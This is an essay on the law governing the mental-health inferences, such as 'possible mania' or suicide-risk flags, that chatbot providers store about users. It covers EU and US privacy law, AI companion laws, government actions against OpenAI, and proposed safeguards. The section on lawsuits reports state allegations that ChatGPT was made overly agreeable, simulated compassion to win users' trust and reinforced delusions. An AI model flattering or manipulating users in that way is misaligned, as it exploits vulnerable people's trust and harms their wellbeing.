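Suppose a provider has stored the label "possible mania" with the account of the woman with the secret mission. She never used those words, no doctor has examined her, and the label may be wrong. Where she lives largely determines what the provider may do with the label and whether she can find out that it exists.

| Law | Does it protect the label? | What follows |
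|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Very probably, as health data | The company needs her explicit consent or another narrow exception |
| US health privacy law (HIPAA) | Usually not | She gains no rights from it |
| Washington's My Health My Data Act | Yes, as inferred health data | The company needs consent unless the label is necessary for a service she requested |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Yes, as an inference | She can ask to see it and limit some uses, but may not be able to have it deleted |

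### Health data in Europe

The GDPR defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveals something about their health status. Its introductory text adds that this includes disease risk, and that the information need not come from a doctor. A label that a classifier assigns to a user can therefore be health data.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has extended this protection to data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people to declare their interests, including their partner's name, for publication online. In August 2022, the court held that publishing the names was processing data about sexual orientation, because readers could deduce a person's orientation from their partner's name.

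Case C-21/23 is closer to the woman's situation. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon, and a competitor objected that the pharmacist hadn't obtained customers' consent to handle their health data. In October 2024, the court ruled that the orders were health data even though a customer might be buying for someone else. It was enough that the medicine was probably for the customer. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by labelling a user's state "possible mania" instead of "mania".

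In a 2023 case involving Meta, C-252/21, the court held that the restrictions apply whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company set out to obtain it. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on social media targeting, the name of a category makes no difference either. If a company used the label "high-energy user" to target people it thought were manic, it would still be processing health data.

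The log of the woman's late-night sessions is a harder case. Sehgal and colleagues found only a weak link between late-night use and depression, so if these rulings are read broadly enough to cover such a link, almost any server log could be sensitive. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a similar law, looks partly at what the organization intends. Under that approach, the log is ordinary data while the company uses it to keep the service running, but becomes health data once the company uses it to look for mania, even if its guesses are unreliable.

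Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing health data unless an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which requires more than accepting general terms. Another allows processing in an emergency to protect someone's life, but only if the person whose data is processed is physically or legally incapable of consenting. A user who can type for an hour would usually not meet that condition, even if their judgment is poor.

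EU countries can also pass laws that allow processing for reasons of substantial public interest. The UK has such a rule for safeguarding, which lets organizations process sensitive data without consent to protect children and some vulnerable adults from harm. This may help explain why Instagram could expand its suicide detection in the UK in 2022 while still leaving out the EU.

Even if the company has a lawful reason to keep the label, the woman can generally ask for a copy of it and ask the company to correct or delete it. Christakis counts flags and classifier outputs as part of the data a chat generates, so sending her only the transcript would be an incomplete response. Getting the label corrected is difficult, though, because "possibly manic" is hard to disprove. Christakis also cites the European Data Protection Board's view that warning users not to share sensitive information is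 not enough when the product keeps inviting them to share it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR. A leaked draft would have limited the strictest protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive trait, undoing much of what the court had decided, but the Commission dropped that change before publication. The published proposal would let companies that develop or run AI systems keep some leftover sensitive data if they try to avoid collecting it and remove what they find. A label that a company created on purpose might not qualify as leftover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve any change.

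### The gap in US federal law

HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbot companies. It restricts who may see a psychiatrist's note of "possible mania" in a patient's file, but usually not who may see the same words stored by a chatbot provider. Geoghegan and Winters point out that HIPAA doesn't protect online searches either, even when a search directly reveals a health condition. HIPAA would apply if a hospital hired the chatbot company to talk to its patients.

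The FTC fills part of this gap through its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which it used against BetterHelp. Its case against Gravy Analytics, which sold location data, is more like a case about inferred labels. Someone's movements can reveal visits to a clinic, and Geoghegan and Winters quote the FTC's warning that exposing such information puts people at risk of "stigma, discrimination, violence and other harms". The FTC alleged that selling sensitive inferences drawn from people's movements was unfair in itself. That argument doesn't require a broken promise, so in principle the agency could use it against a chatbot provider that openly sold distress labels. But Gravy Analytics settled, and no court tested the argument.

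The FTC also requires some companies outside HIPAA to notify people when health records leak. That rule covers health apps and other online services that hold personal health records. It is less clear whether the rule covers a mental-state label in a general chatbot account, which the user never thought of as a health record.

### State laws that name inferences

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, was written to fill this gap. It protects information that identifies a person's past, present or future mental health, expressly including data that a company infers from non-health information, such as by machine learning. The act defines collecting health data to include inferring it. If the woman lives in Seattle, the provider therefore collects health data when its software infers that she may be manic, even if it already held all her messages lawfully.

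The company then needs her consent unless the label is necessary to provide something she asked for. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The company could argue that a safe reply is part of the service, so its software may briefly recognize signs of mania without her consent. It would have more trouble arguing that it needs to keep the label for six months to answer tonight's message. To sell the label, it would need her signed authorization, which expires after a year. She can also have the label deleted and can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

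California's privacy law counts an inference as personal information if a company uses it to build a profile reflecting things such as a person's "psychological trends". The state's attorney general concluded in a 2022 opinion that a business must disclose the inferences it has generated internally to people who ask what it knows about them. The business can protect its algorithm as a trade secret, but it can't withhold an inference merely by calling it a trade secret. The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they may give it weight.

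The woman's right to delete the label is weaker. California's deletion right covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer, and she didn't supply the label "possible mania". Even if the company had to delete all five nights of chats at her request, it might be able to keep the label.

California also gives people the right to limit how a business uses their sensitive information, including health information, if the business uses it to infer things about them. The state's regulations make an exception for uses reasonably necessary to protect someone's physical safety. A company could rely on that exception to show a suicidal user a helpline number, but not to choose an advertisement.

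A separate California law extends medical confidentiality to apps that offer mental health services, and it expressly covers inferred information about a user's mental disorder. But it applies only to services marketed as facilitating mental health care. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT is a general assistant, although Florida's *Complaint* against the company alleges that OpenAI's social media posts promote ChatGPT for managing health care. If a court accepted that this marketing extended to mental health, an inference of "possible mania" in a chatbot account might be protected much like a note in a medical file.

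Maryland limits the collection and sale of sensitive data more than the other states do. Its privacy law lets companies collect such data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the consumer requested, and bans its sale. A company can't get around the collection limit by obtaining the consumer's consent. Geoghegan and Winters present the law as a model for other states.

India appears to be moving in the other direction. Its 2011 rules treat information about mental health as sensitive and require written consent to collect it. The 2023 data protection act has no stricter standard for health data, the technology lawyer Dhruv Garg told Scroll. A company would have to treat the label "possible mania" with special care under the older rules, but could treat it like any other personal data under the newer act.

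### Restrictions on making the inference

The laws above mostly regulate data, while the EU's AI Act regulates uses of AI. The Act's rules on "emotion recognition" probably don't apply to a mania classifier, because all of them, including the workplace ban, cover only systems that use biometric data.

In guidance from February 2025, the European Commission gave sentiment analysis of written text as an example of what the act's ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools does not cover. Under the same guidance, the ban does cover inferences from how someone types. A company that judged the woman's excitement from the speed and rhythm of her typing could therefore face stricter rules than one that read her message about a secret mission, although the message reveals far more.

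If she spoke to the chatbot aloud, software that used only a transcript would be analyzing text, while software that also used her pitch and pace would be using biometric data. Even then, the company could argue that mania is a medical condition, not an emotion. The act lists happiness, sadness and excitement among its examples of emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, but it doesn't address psychiatric symptoms.

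This gap reduces what companies must tell users. Outside workplaces and schools, the act doesn't ban emotion recognition, but it requires companies to tell people when such a system is operating on them, with an exception for some law enforcement uses. A provider that infers distress from text has no such duty under those provisions. The GDPR still requires it to explain its use of personal data, but it can do so in a privacy policy that few users will read.

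Illinois has come closer to restricting the inference itself. Under a law that took effect in August 2025, licensed therapists may not let AI "detect emotions or mental states", and the wording isn't limited to faces or voices. However, the rule applies to few of the conversations at issue. A psychologist in Chicago couldn't have software label her patient as possibly manic, but a chatbot company that doesn't offer therapy could apply the same label to thousands of people there. Although lawmakers wanted clinicians to make these judgments, the restriction applies where a trained person is present to catch a mistake.

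### Restrictions on using it to sell things

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers text. Since February 2025, companies in the EU may not use AI to exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts their behavior and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

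Suppose the chatbot used the woman's label to press her at 4 a.m. to book first-class flights for her mission, and she spent her savings. That could break the rule if her mania counts as a disability. EU law generally describes disability as a long-term impairment, so someone with bipolar disorder would have a better claim than someone having a single episode after a course of steroids. Grief and ordinary loneliness don't clearly count as disabilities. A separate ban on manipulative techniques may protect grieving or lonely users, but it also requires significant harm, so neither rule would stop a company from showing a sad person an ad for an overpriced product.

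The EU's Digital Services Act is broader for advertising because it doesn't require harm. It bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses health data or other special category data, even with the user's consent. Instagram, for example, couldn't lawfully use a "possible mania" label to pick ads for a user in Paris. The Act also bans ads based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

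That rule may not cover ads inside a chatbot. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public, which describes Instagram much better than a private conversation. The GDPR would still require explicit consent to use the label for ads. A provider might avoid both laws by matching ads only to the words of the current chat. But OpenAI's ad software uses several turns of a conversation to infer what the user wants. This resembles profiling more closely the more it relies on conclusions about the person instead of the topic.

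The Court of Justice also ruled in October 2024, in a case the privacy campaigner Max Schrems brought against Meta (C-446/21), that a social network can't target ads using all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data. An AI provider that obtained valid consent for ads would still have to justify drawing on years of conversations.

Utah passed a law on mental health chatbots in 2025. A company that runs one may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. It must label ads clearly and, with narrow exceptions, may not sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information. It must also tell users that they're talking to AI. The law covers everything the user types, so applying it doesn't require a classifier to separate sensitive messages from ordinary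 ones.

The Utah law's weakness is its definition of the chatbots it covers. It applies to those that a company presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. A therapy app in Utah couldn't use the message "I wake at three every night" to show a mattress ad. Whether ChatGPT could do so depends on what a reasonable person would believe about it. Kwesi and colleagues found people who relied on general chatbots for mental health support and assumed that medical privacy rules applied, which is some evidence that the definition could cover ChatGPT. OpenAI would no doubt reply that it doesn't sell ChatGPT as a therapist.

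### Laws that require companies to look

While these laws discourage companies from drawing conclusions about users' mental health, others require them to watch for signs that a user is suicidal. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer that user to a crisis service. Companies must also remind users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

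California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a company may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish it on its website. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many referrals they made, without users' personal information, and use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

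In 2026, Washington and Oregon passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. Companies have to decide for themselves whether a dark joke or a song lyric counts as expressing suicidal thoughts.

None of these laws clearly requires a company to label anyone "possibly manic" or to compare the woman's fifth night with her first. They concern what a user *expresses* about suicide and self-harm, and she has expressed nothing about either. A company that compares the nights anyway is making its own choice about safety and can't simply point to a legal duty.

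It's also uncertain which chatbots count as companions. New York's definition covers software that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a personal dialogue. California's covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. ChatGPT could meet both definitions for someone who confides in it every night, even if other users only want help with spreadsheets. A company can't easily tell these users apart without examining their chats, so the cautious course is to apply the protocol to everyone.

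Courts could create wider duties than lawmakers have. In 1976, California's Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The court based that duty on the relationship between therapist and patient, and chatbot companies can argue they have no such relationship with users. If courts rejected that argument, a stored label suggesting violence could help establish what the company knew. A label of "possible mania" alone would be much weaker evidence, since most people in a manic episode don't attack anyone.

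### Detecting people without keeping records

A company can meet a duty to detect suicidal users while also meeting a duty to minimize data. Suppose a man in California tells a companion chatbot that he wants to die. A classifier scores the message for suicide risk, the chatbot shows him a crisis line, and the software adds one to that year's count of referrals, then deletes the score. The man has received the help that SB 243 requires, and the company can file its annual report without knowing which users it referred.

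In practice, the company will want to keep more, because if the man later says that he never saw a crisis line, it will need evidence that he did. It could store only the date and time of the referral, but a note that his account received a suicide referral at 4:10 a.m. reveals almost as much as a label reading "suicidal". The note is therefore sensitive data under one law, even though the company keeps it to prove that it followed another.

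Counting referrals also doesn't show how many people the protocol missed. California's requirement for evidence-based methods is therefore a reason to have people review some unflagged chats, though data minimization means reviewing as few as possible. Companies could satisfy both by reviewing a random sample and deleting it soon afterward.

Penalties could push companies to flag too many users for suicidal thoughts. A user who gets an unnecessary helpline message has little to sue over, while the family of someone who got none may have a strong case. A cautious company would so lower its classifier's threshold and accept more false alarms. If it also stored the flags, it would hold false records of suicidal thoughts for many people.

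The GDPR requires personal data to be adequate as well as relevant and limited to what is necessary, so a company with a sound legal basis needn't delete so much that its safety checks stop working. But it must be able to say what each record is for. It might justify keeping a suicide-risk flag for 30 days because the danger can return within that time. It couldn't use the flag to train an ad system during those 30 days, because the GDPR's purpose limitation rule bars reusing data for an incompatible purpose.

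From January 2027, companies in Washington State will have to look for suicidal users under the new AI companion law while also following the My Health My Data Act, which treats the resulting inference as health data. The older act's exceptions cover matters such as fraud and security but don't mention suicide prevention. Companies would be safest treating the check as part of the service, telling users about it, and keeping the result only as long as the crisis plausibly lasts.

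### Investigations and lawsuits against OpenAI

Several governments took action against OpenAI in 2026, mostly over unsafe or deceptive behavior and less over privacy. No court appears to have ruled on whether the states' main allegations are true.

| Action in 2026 | Main subject | Privacy element | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's lawsuit, June 1 | Unsafe design and misleading safety claims | Collection of data from children under 13 | Allegations |
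| Multistate subpoena, June 12 | Effects on users, including advertising and flattery | Handling of consumer and health data | Request for documents |
| Eight states' lawsuits, October 14 | Harm to children and misleading safety claims | Not prominent in the reported claims | Allegations |
| FTC demands, October 14 | Safety incidents and safeguards | Documents about privacy policies | Investigation |
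| California's lawsuit, November | Misleading safety claims and risky models | Not prominent in the reported claims | Allegations |

Only one of the ten counts in Florida's *Complaint* is based on data collection. The state alleges that children under 13 can open accounts by giving a false birth date, and that OpenAI collects their information, including health information, without telling their parents or getting the parents' consent. The state relies on the standards in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act but brings the claim under Florida's law on unfair business practices.

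A central question will be what OpenAI knew, because the federal act applies to services aimed at children and to companies with actual knowledge that they are collecting a child's data. Florida alleges that OpenAI has that knowledge. OpenAI's age prediction only classifies users as under or over 18, so a prediction that someone is a minor doesn't show that the company knew she was 11. More precise predictions could protect younger children better, but they would also make it harder for the company to claim it didn't know their ages.

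Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and it alleges that tens of thousands of users in the state are under 13. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be $200 million, though courts may count violations differently.

The complaint also describes practices that affect adults. It alleges that OpenAI gathers information about Floridians' health, finances and relationships, often because ChatGPT asks for it, and by default uses conversations to improve its models. In another count, Florida argues that users face take-it-or-leave-it terms and have no reasonable chance to understand how the product works. This resembles the objection that accepting terms isn't consent to mental-state inference, but Florida's argument is mainly about safety. The data claims concern what users told ChatGPT and don't address what OpenAI inferred about them.

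Florida wants OpenAI to collect less data and protect people better, but these aims can conflict. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state asks the court to bar the company from processing minors' data without notice, parental consent, a way to opt out and meaningful data minimization. The state also faults OpenAI for not verifying ages adequately. To treat minors' data differently, the company has to identify which users are minors, which may mean collecting an ID or a selfie from adults too.

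The multistate subpoena is more directly relevant to inferred labels. It seeks documents on advertising, user engagement, "handling of consumer data and health data", minors, older people and flattery by the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). The documents on health data and advertising could show whether OpenAI labels distressed users and what else it does with the labels. But a subpoena doesn't establish that the company did anything wrong. OpenAI said it would respond constructively and took the attorneys general's concerns seriously, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

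Reports disagree on how many states are involved in the OpenAI probe. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* put the number at 42 and said New York's attorney general led the effort, while the Associated Press wrote only of several states. Some confusion is possible because 42 attorneys general also signed a December 2025 letter demanding that AI companies adopt safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

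In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately. The suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so they are better treated as one set of allegations than as eight independent investigations. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion to win users' trust, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that the company misled people about these risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

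If those states win, OpenAI may have to infer more about its users, because a court order to stop reinforcing delusions would in effect require the company to recognize them, at least well enough to change a reply. OpenAI has reason to take the threat seriously. The suits followed Meta's $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety, as Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. California then sued in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

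The FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to an Axios report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), the agency sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to use its legal powers to question executives. In September 2025, it had asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use personal information from conversations. That inquiry was a study, and the FTC didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

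Regulators have made few findings about chatbots that people confide in. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million. It found that the company had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, explained its practices poorly and failed to check users' ages. The company had promoted Replika as a way to improve users' mood, but the regulator didn't need to decide whether the company had inferred anything about their mental health.

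## Proposed limits and safeguards

Engineers, lawyers and campaigners have proposed further limits on what providers may infer about users, how long they may keep it and how they may use it. The same limit can help a user who was wrongly flagged and harm one who was correctly flagged. Suppose that on Monday the nurse who writes crime novels asks a chatbot about a fatal overdose for her plot, and a widower asks a similar question because he wants to die. A classifier flags both for suicidal intent. On Thursday, each asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take. The nurse is asking for her father, and the widower is still in danger.

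### Inferring without keeping a record

The strictest limit on storage would let the provider use an inference only within the chat that produced it. The chatbot would offer a crisis line on Monday, and the software would delete the score when the chat ended. A mistaken label could then not affect the nurse's chat on Thursday, influence an ad or appear in a lawsuit. The main objection is that some dangers become clear only across several chats, which is OpenAI's reason for creating safety summaries. Without a record of Monday's chat, Thursday's question looks harmless from both users. The chatbot could ask why they want to know, but the widower might not tell the truth.

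Deleting a user's mental-state score achieves little if the provider keeps the chat, because it can run the classifier again. A stronger safeguard would erase both. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute as evidence that this is feasible. Apple sends some AI requests to servers it designed so that they can't keep a user's data after answering, and Apple can't access the data. But a provider that can't see any chats can't count the suicidal users its classifier misses.

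A provider could also run the classifier on the user's phone, where it would show a helpline number and report nothing. This would avoid a central list of flagged users. But the provider would still receive the messages unless the chatbot ran on the phone too.

On-device checks have met strong opposition before. In 2021, Apple announced software that would check photos for known child abuse images before an iPhone uploaded them to its cloud service. Security researchers warned that governments could make Apple search for other material, and the company later abandoned the plan. A suicide classifier that reports nothing is less dangerous than Apple's software, which was designed to report matches. Still, a later update could add reporting, so outsiders would need to check each new version.

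Keeping flags for a short time is a compromise. If the provider kept each flag for 30 days, the chatbot could connect the widower's two questions, and the nurse's mistaken flag would eventually disappear. But a court order can override a deletion schedule, as one did to OpenAI's in the New York Times case.

*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law from three US advocacy groups, would generally stop companies from keeping chat logs for more than five years. It defines a chat log as what the user provides, what the chatbot produces, or a record of either. A classifier's score may be none of these, so the limit might not apply to the scores that Anthropic can keep for seven years.

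### Publishing totals without exposing individuals

Even a total count of flagged users can reveal something about one person. Suppose a provider publishes this count for a small town, and it rises from two to three just after a local teacher starts using the chatbot. Her neighbors may guess that she was flagged.

Differential privacy limits what a published total can reveal about any one person by adding random noise to the total. A method meets the standard if adding or removing any one person changes the probability of each possible published result by a factor of at most e^ε. The provider chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more privacy. One person can change a count of users by at most one, so the provider can meet the standard by drawing the noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve centered on zero, with a scale of 1/ε.

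If ε is 0.1, the scale is 10, and the noise falls between −30 and +30 about 95% of the time. The table shows how noise of +12 would change a large count and a small one.

| True count | Published count | Range of published counts, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,012 | 970 to 1,030 |
| 3 | 15 | −27 to 33 |

The large count is still useful, but the small one is now almost meaningless, which protects the teacher. A neighbor who thought there was a 50% chance that the teacher was in the count could become at most 52.5% sure after seeing the published number. The drawback is that outsiders couldn't spot a real cluster of three people with the same new delusion, though the provider's safety staff could still look at the exact count.

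The protection weakens with each count the provider publishes. In the worst case, 52 weekly counts would bring the total ε to 5.2, and the neighbor's confidence could rise from 50% to more than 99%. The provider therefore has to set a limit on ε for the whole year and divide it among everything it publishes. Counts of messages would also need far more noise, because one person can send hundreds.

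At ChatGPT's scale, the noise added by differential privacy would barely affect the accuracy of a published total. An error of 30 is negligible compared with OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 weekly users with possible psychosis or mania, and classifier mistakes could cause an error thousands of times larger. Anthropic's Clio relies on minimum group sizes and other filters, which don't provide the same mathematical guarantee. But differential privacy protects only what the provider publishes and doesn't limit what the company does with the individual labels behind the total.

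### Keeping safety data away from advertising

A provider could store safety flags in a separate database that its advertising and product teams cannot open. Christakis recommends giving each employee only the access a task requires, for only as long as the task takes, and recording every access in a log that nobody can alter. An outside auditor could then inspect the permissions and the log. The auditor could also create test accounts, trigger distress flags on half of them, and check whether the two halves later receive different ads.

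Complete separation is impossible if the company also promises to keep ads out of distressing conversations. The advertising system must at least receive a refusal when it may not show an ad. If it stores those refusals, its records may show that the widower gets no ads in nine chats out of ten, which would effectively label him as distressed. The company would need to delete the refusals or mix them with refusals made for unrelated reasons.

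Access controls can also fail because the same executives run both sides of the business and can change the permissions. Once a company has trained a single model on both safety flags and shopping behavior, database permissions cannot separate what the model learned from each. King and colleagues describe purpose limitation as underdeveloped for language models.

Legal bans on particular uses would make such a change riskier for the company. Some US state bills would require companies to collect less data, while others would ban selling chat logs or using them for ads, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026). The model law by Winters and colleagues would ban both. Users could sue for $5,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Two members of Congress introduced a federal version in July 2026, and EPIC, one of the groups behind the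 model law, welcomed it.

The model law also restricts "emotional profiling", which means inferring a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities, but it exempts the processing of chats for user safety, so a provider can still flag the widower. This exemption may leave a gap, because the law bans most other uses of labels created through emotional profiling, and a label created for safety doesn't count as one. If a stored score isn't a chat log either, a company could argue that it may use the score to choose ads or even sell it. A sentence banning any other use of safety labels would close the gap.

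Companies could challenge these bans as restrictions on speech. In 2011, the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the use of doctors' prescribing records in drug marketing. Winters and colleagues say they drafted their model legislation to survive constitutional challenges, but no court has tested it.

### Checking accuracy from outside

Publishing a classifier's error rates for each language and group would show who gets the most false alarms and whose distress the software tends to miss. But these rates are hard to measure. If a classifier catches about 90% of real cases, reviewers need roughly 140 confirmed cases to measure that rate to within five percentage points. If 0.15% of users are real cases, finding that many would take a random sample of more than 90,000 users, and the company would need a separate sample for each language.

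A company could measure its error rates without reading strangers' chats or guessing their race by recruiting volunteers who share their chats, state their background and talk to a clinician. The interviews would also show whether a flag was right about the person and not only about the text. Volunteers may differ from other users, so the error rates would be approximate, but publishing them would still be much better than publishing none.

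Outside clinicians and researchers could audit these figures by judging a sample of flagged and unflagged chats without seeing the classifier's output. The auditors should draw the sample themselves, because the company could leave out the classifier's worst mistakes. The 2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) has a separate column for independent audits, so lawmakers are at least considering them.

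Public reporting rules can encourage companies to infer more about their users' mental states. Winters and colleagues would require companies to assess their chatbots for the risk of emotional dependence and publish information about the results at least every quarter. Their evidence of dependence includes patterns of use that suggest someone is substituting the chatbot for human relationships. Companies could estimate the risk from tests and volunteers, but many would probably find it cheaper to classify every user.

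Ethics review addresses a different harm, experiments that affect users' emotions without their knowledge. An outside board could examine these experiments before they begin, with the power to stop them. Facebook relied on an internal review, but its leaked Australian research did not go through it. Meslin warned that criticism could drive research underground, which is a reason for the board to cover unpublished product tests as well as studies meant for journals. Because companies constantly compare versions of their chatbots, the board would have to approve routine, low-risk tests in batches and focus on those likely to change how people feel.

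### A right to reasonable inferences

Most privacy rights concern the data a company collects. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that people also need protection from what companies infer from that data. Their proposal covers inferences that invade privacy or damage a reputation, and those that are hard to verify but affect important decisions. A flag for suicidal intent could fall into either group.

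Before using an inference about users' mental states on a large scale, a company would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. A provider could probably justify checking chats for suicidal intent to show a crisis line. It would struggle to justify inferring depression from late-night activity to target ads, because the activity is weak evidence of depression and the targeting doesn't help the user. The company would have to justify each use of an inference separately.

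People could then contest an inference and add information. The nurse could explain that she writes crime novels. The company would have to consider this but wouldn't have to change its conclusion, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to leave companies free to make their own assessments. They distinguish claims that someone can check, such as that a person owns a home, from predictions, such as that the person will default on a loan. An inference about the nurse's state of mind on Monday is closer to a prediction.

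Trade secrets are the main practical obstacle to disclosure. Wachter and Mittelstadt acknowledge that European rules on trade secrets and intellectual property could block access to a company's methods. At a minimum, they want companies to disclose an inference's purpose, any use of stand-ins for sensitive traits, and any counterintuitive link between the data and the conclusion. A company could do that without publishing its model. Germany used to have a similar requirement for credit scoring, which called for scientifically sound methods and data relevant to the prediction.

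There is also a philosophical objection, based on the principle that people who waive their privacy over some information also waive it over whatever others infer from it (discussed in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*). On this view, the widower can't complain if the provider concludes from his messages that he is suicidal. That seems right for a friend who quietly draws the same conclusion, but a provider can record its conclusion, attach it to an account and act on it for years. Even if the inference doesn't violate his privacy, he has good reason to demand that it be accurate and that the provider not use it against him.

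### Information fiduciaries

A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, whom the law requires to act in another person's interests. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), the law professor Jack Balkin argues that digital companies should owe similar duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty to the people whose data they hold, and that these duties should also bind anyone with whom the company shares the data. A provider that used a widower's despair to sell him something would breach its duty of loyalty even if its privacy policy allowed it.

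*Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (Balkin, 2014) also presents fiduciary duties as a way to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment, as bans on particular uses might. Such duties already stop lawyers from selling their clients' secrets.

Khan and Pozen, introducing their essay *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, called this constitutional benefit "probably chimerical". They also objected that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with those of users when the company makes its money from advertising. They thought the proposal would distract from the real causes of harm, which in Facebook's case were its business model and market dominance.

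Marks (2026), in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, agrees that the proposal never took hold in law, but thinks it suits chatbots better than social networks. Fiduciary law has always required a defined purpose, a real delegation of responsibility by the user, and vulnerability based on trust. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and companions, which encourages all three. Marks wants courts to consider how a company markets and designs a system, how the system presents itself and how people actually rely on it. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to escape the resulting duties.

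This answer is persuasive for an app sold as a therapist, but weaker for ChatGPT, which people also use for tasks such as making spreadsheets. It also doesn't remove the conflict with advertisers. Fiduciary duties can also conflict with one another. If the widower describes a plan for tonight, the duty of care may justify calling his sister, even though that would breach confidentiality. Courts have spent decades settling such conflicts for doctors and therapists, and would have to start again for chatbots.

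### A privilege for chatbot conversations

Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege" that would keep some conversations out of court, much as the law protects what people tell a therapist. In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins objects that privileges protect human relationships in which the listener has an enforceable duty of secrecy. A chatbot has no license to lose, and a provider can change its terms. Robbins also warns that a privilege would mostly shield companies from scrutiny, and that people could hide ordinary evidence by passing it through a chatbot.

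Supporters of a privilege reply, as DT Next's opinion article *Chatbot confessions* does, that people censor themselves without an assurance of privacy, and that many turn to AI because they have no safe, affordable person to tell. Robbins counters that users already confide in services without a privilege, so any gain in honesty is speculative. Interviews by Kwesi and colleagues partly support him, because some participants wrongly believed medical privacy law already protected their chats. A privilege might not make these people more open, but it would give them the protection they think they have.

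Lawmakers could give the privilege to the user alone, which would reduce the risk of it shielding companies. OpenAI then couldn't invoke it against a family that sued over a suicide, provided the law let the family waive it on the dead person's behalf. Part of the problem may need no new privilege. Roth and Wexler (2026) argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* that existing rules already protect some chats that people need in order to get help from their lawyers. Those rules wouldn't cover the widower's confession, which has nothing to do with legal advice.

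Robbins would instead have lawmakers limit how long companies keep sensitive chats and what else they use them for, require independent audits, and allow disclosure in emergencies under a judge's supervision. These rules would also protect users who are never involved in a court case. But waiting for a judge could be fatal if someone is in immediate danger, so the review would sometimes have to come after the disclosure.

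### Sealed Mode

Christakis combines several of these limits in a proposed "Sealed Mode" for health and well-being. Providers wouldn't use sealed conversations for advertising, and could train models on them only under narrow safety exceptions. They would delete the conversations quickly, and staff could read them only under defined criteria. Providers could still store memories of a user's earlier health conversations, but only in a separate profile that the user could see and delete.

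This would give the widower some continuity without exposing his history to the rest of the company, but he would have to open the right window. Few people choose a privacy mode in a crisis, and if the software switched him automatically, it would first have to infer that he was distressed. Robbins calls a similar idea, a "therapy mode" with its own legal privilege, brittle in practice because people mix purposes in one conversation.

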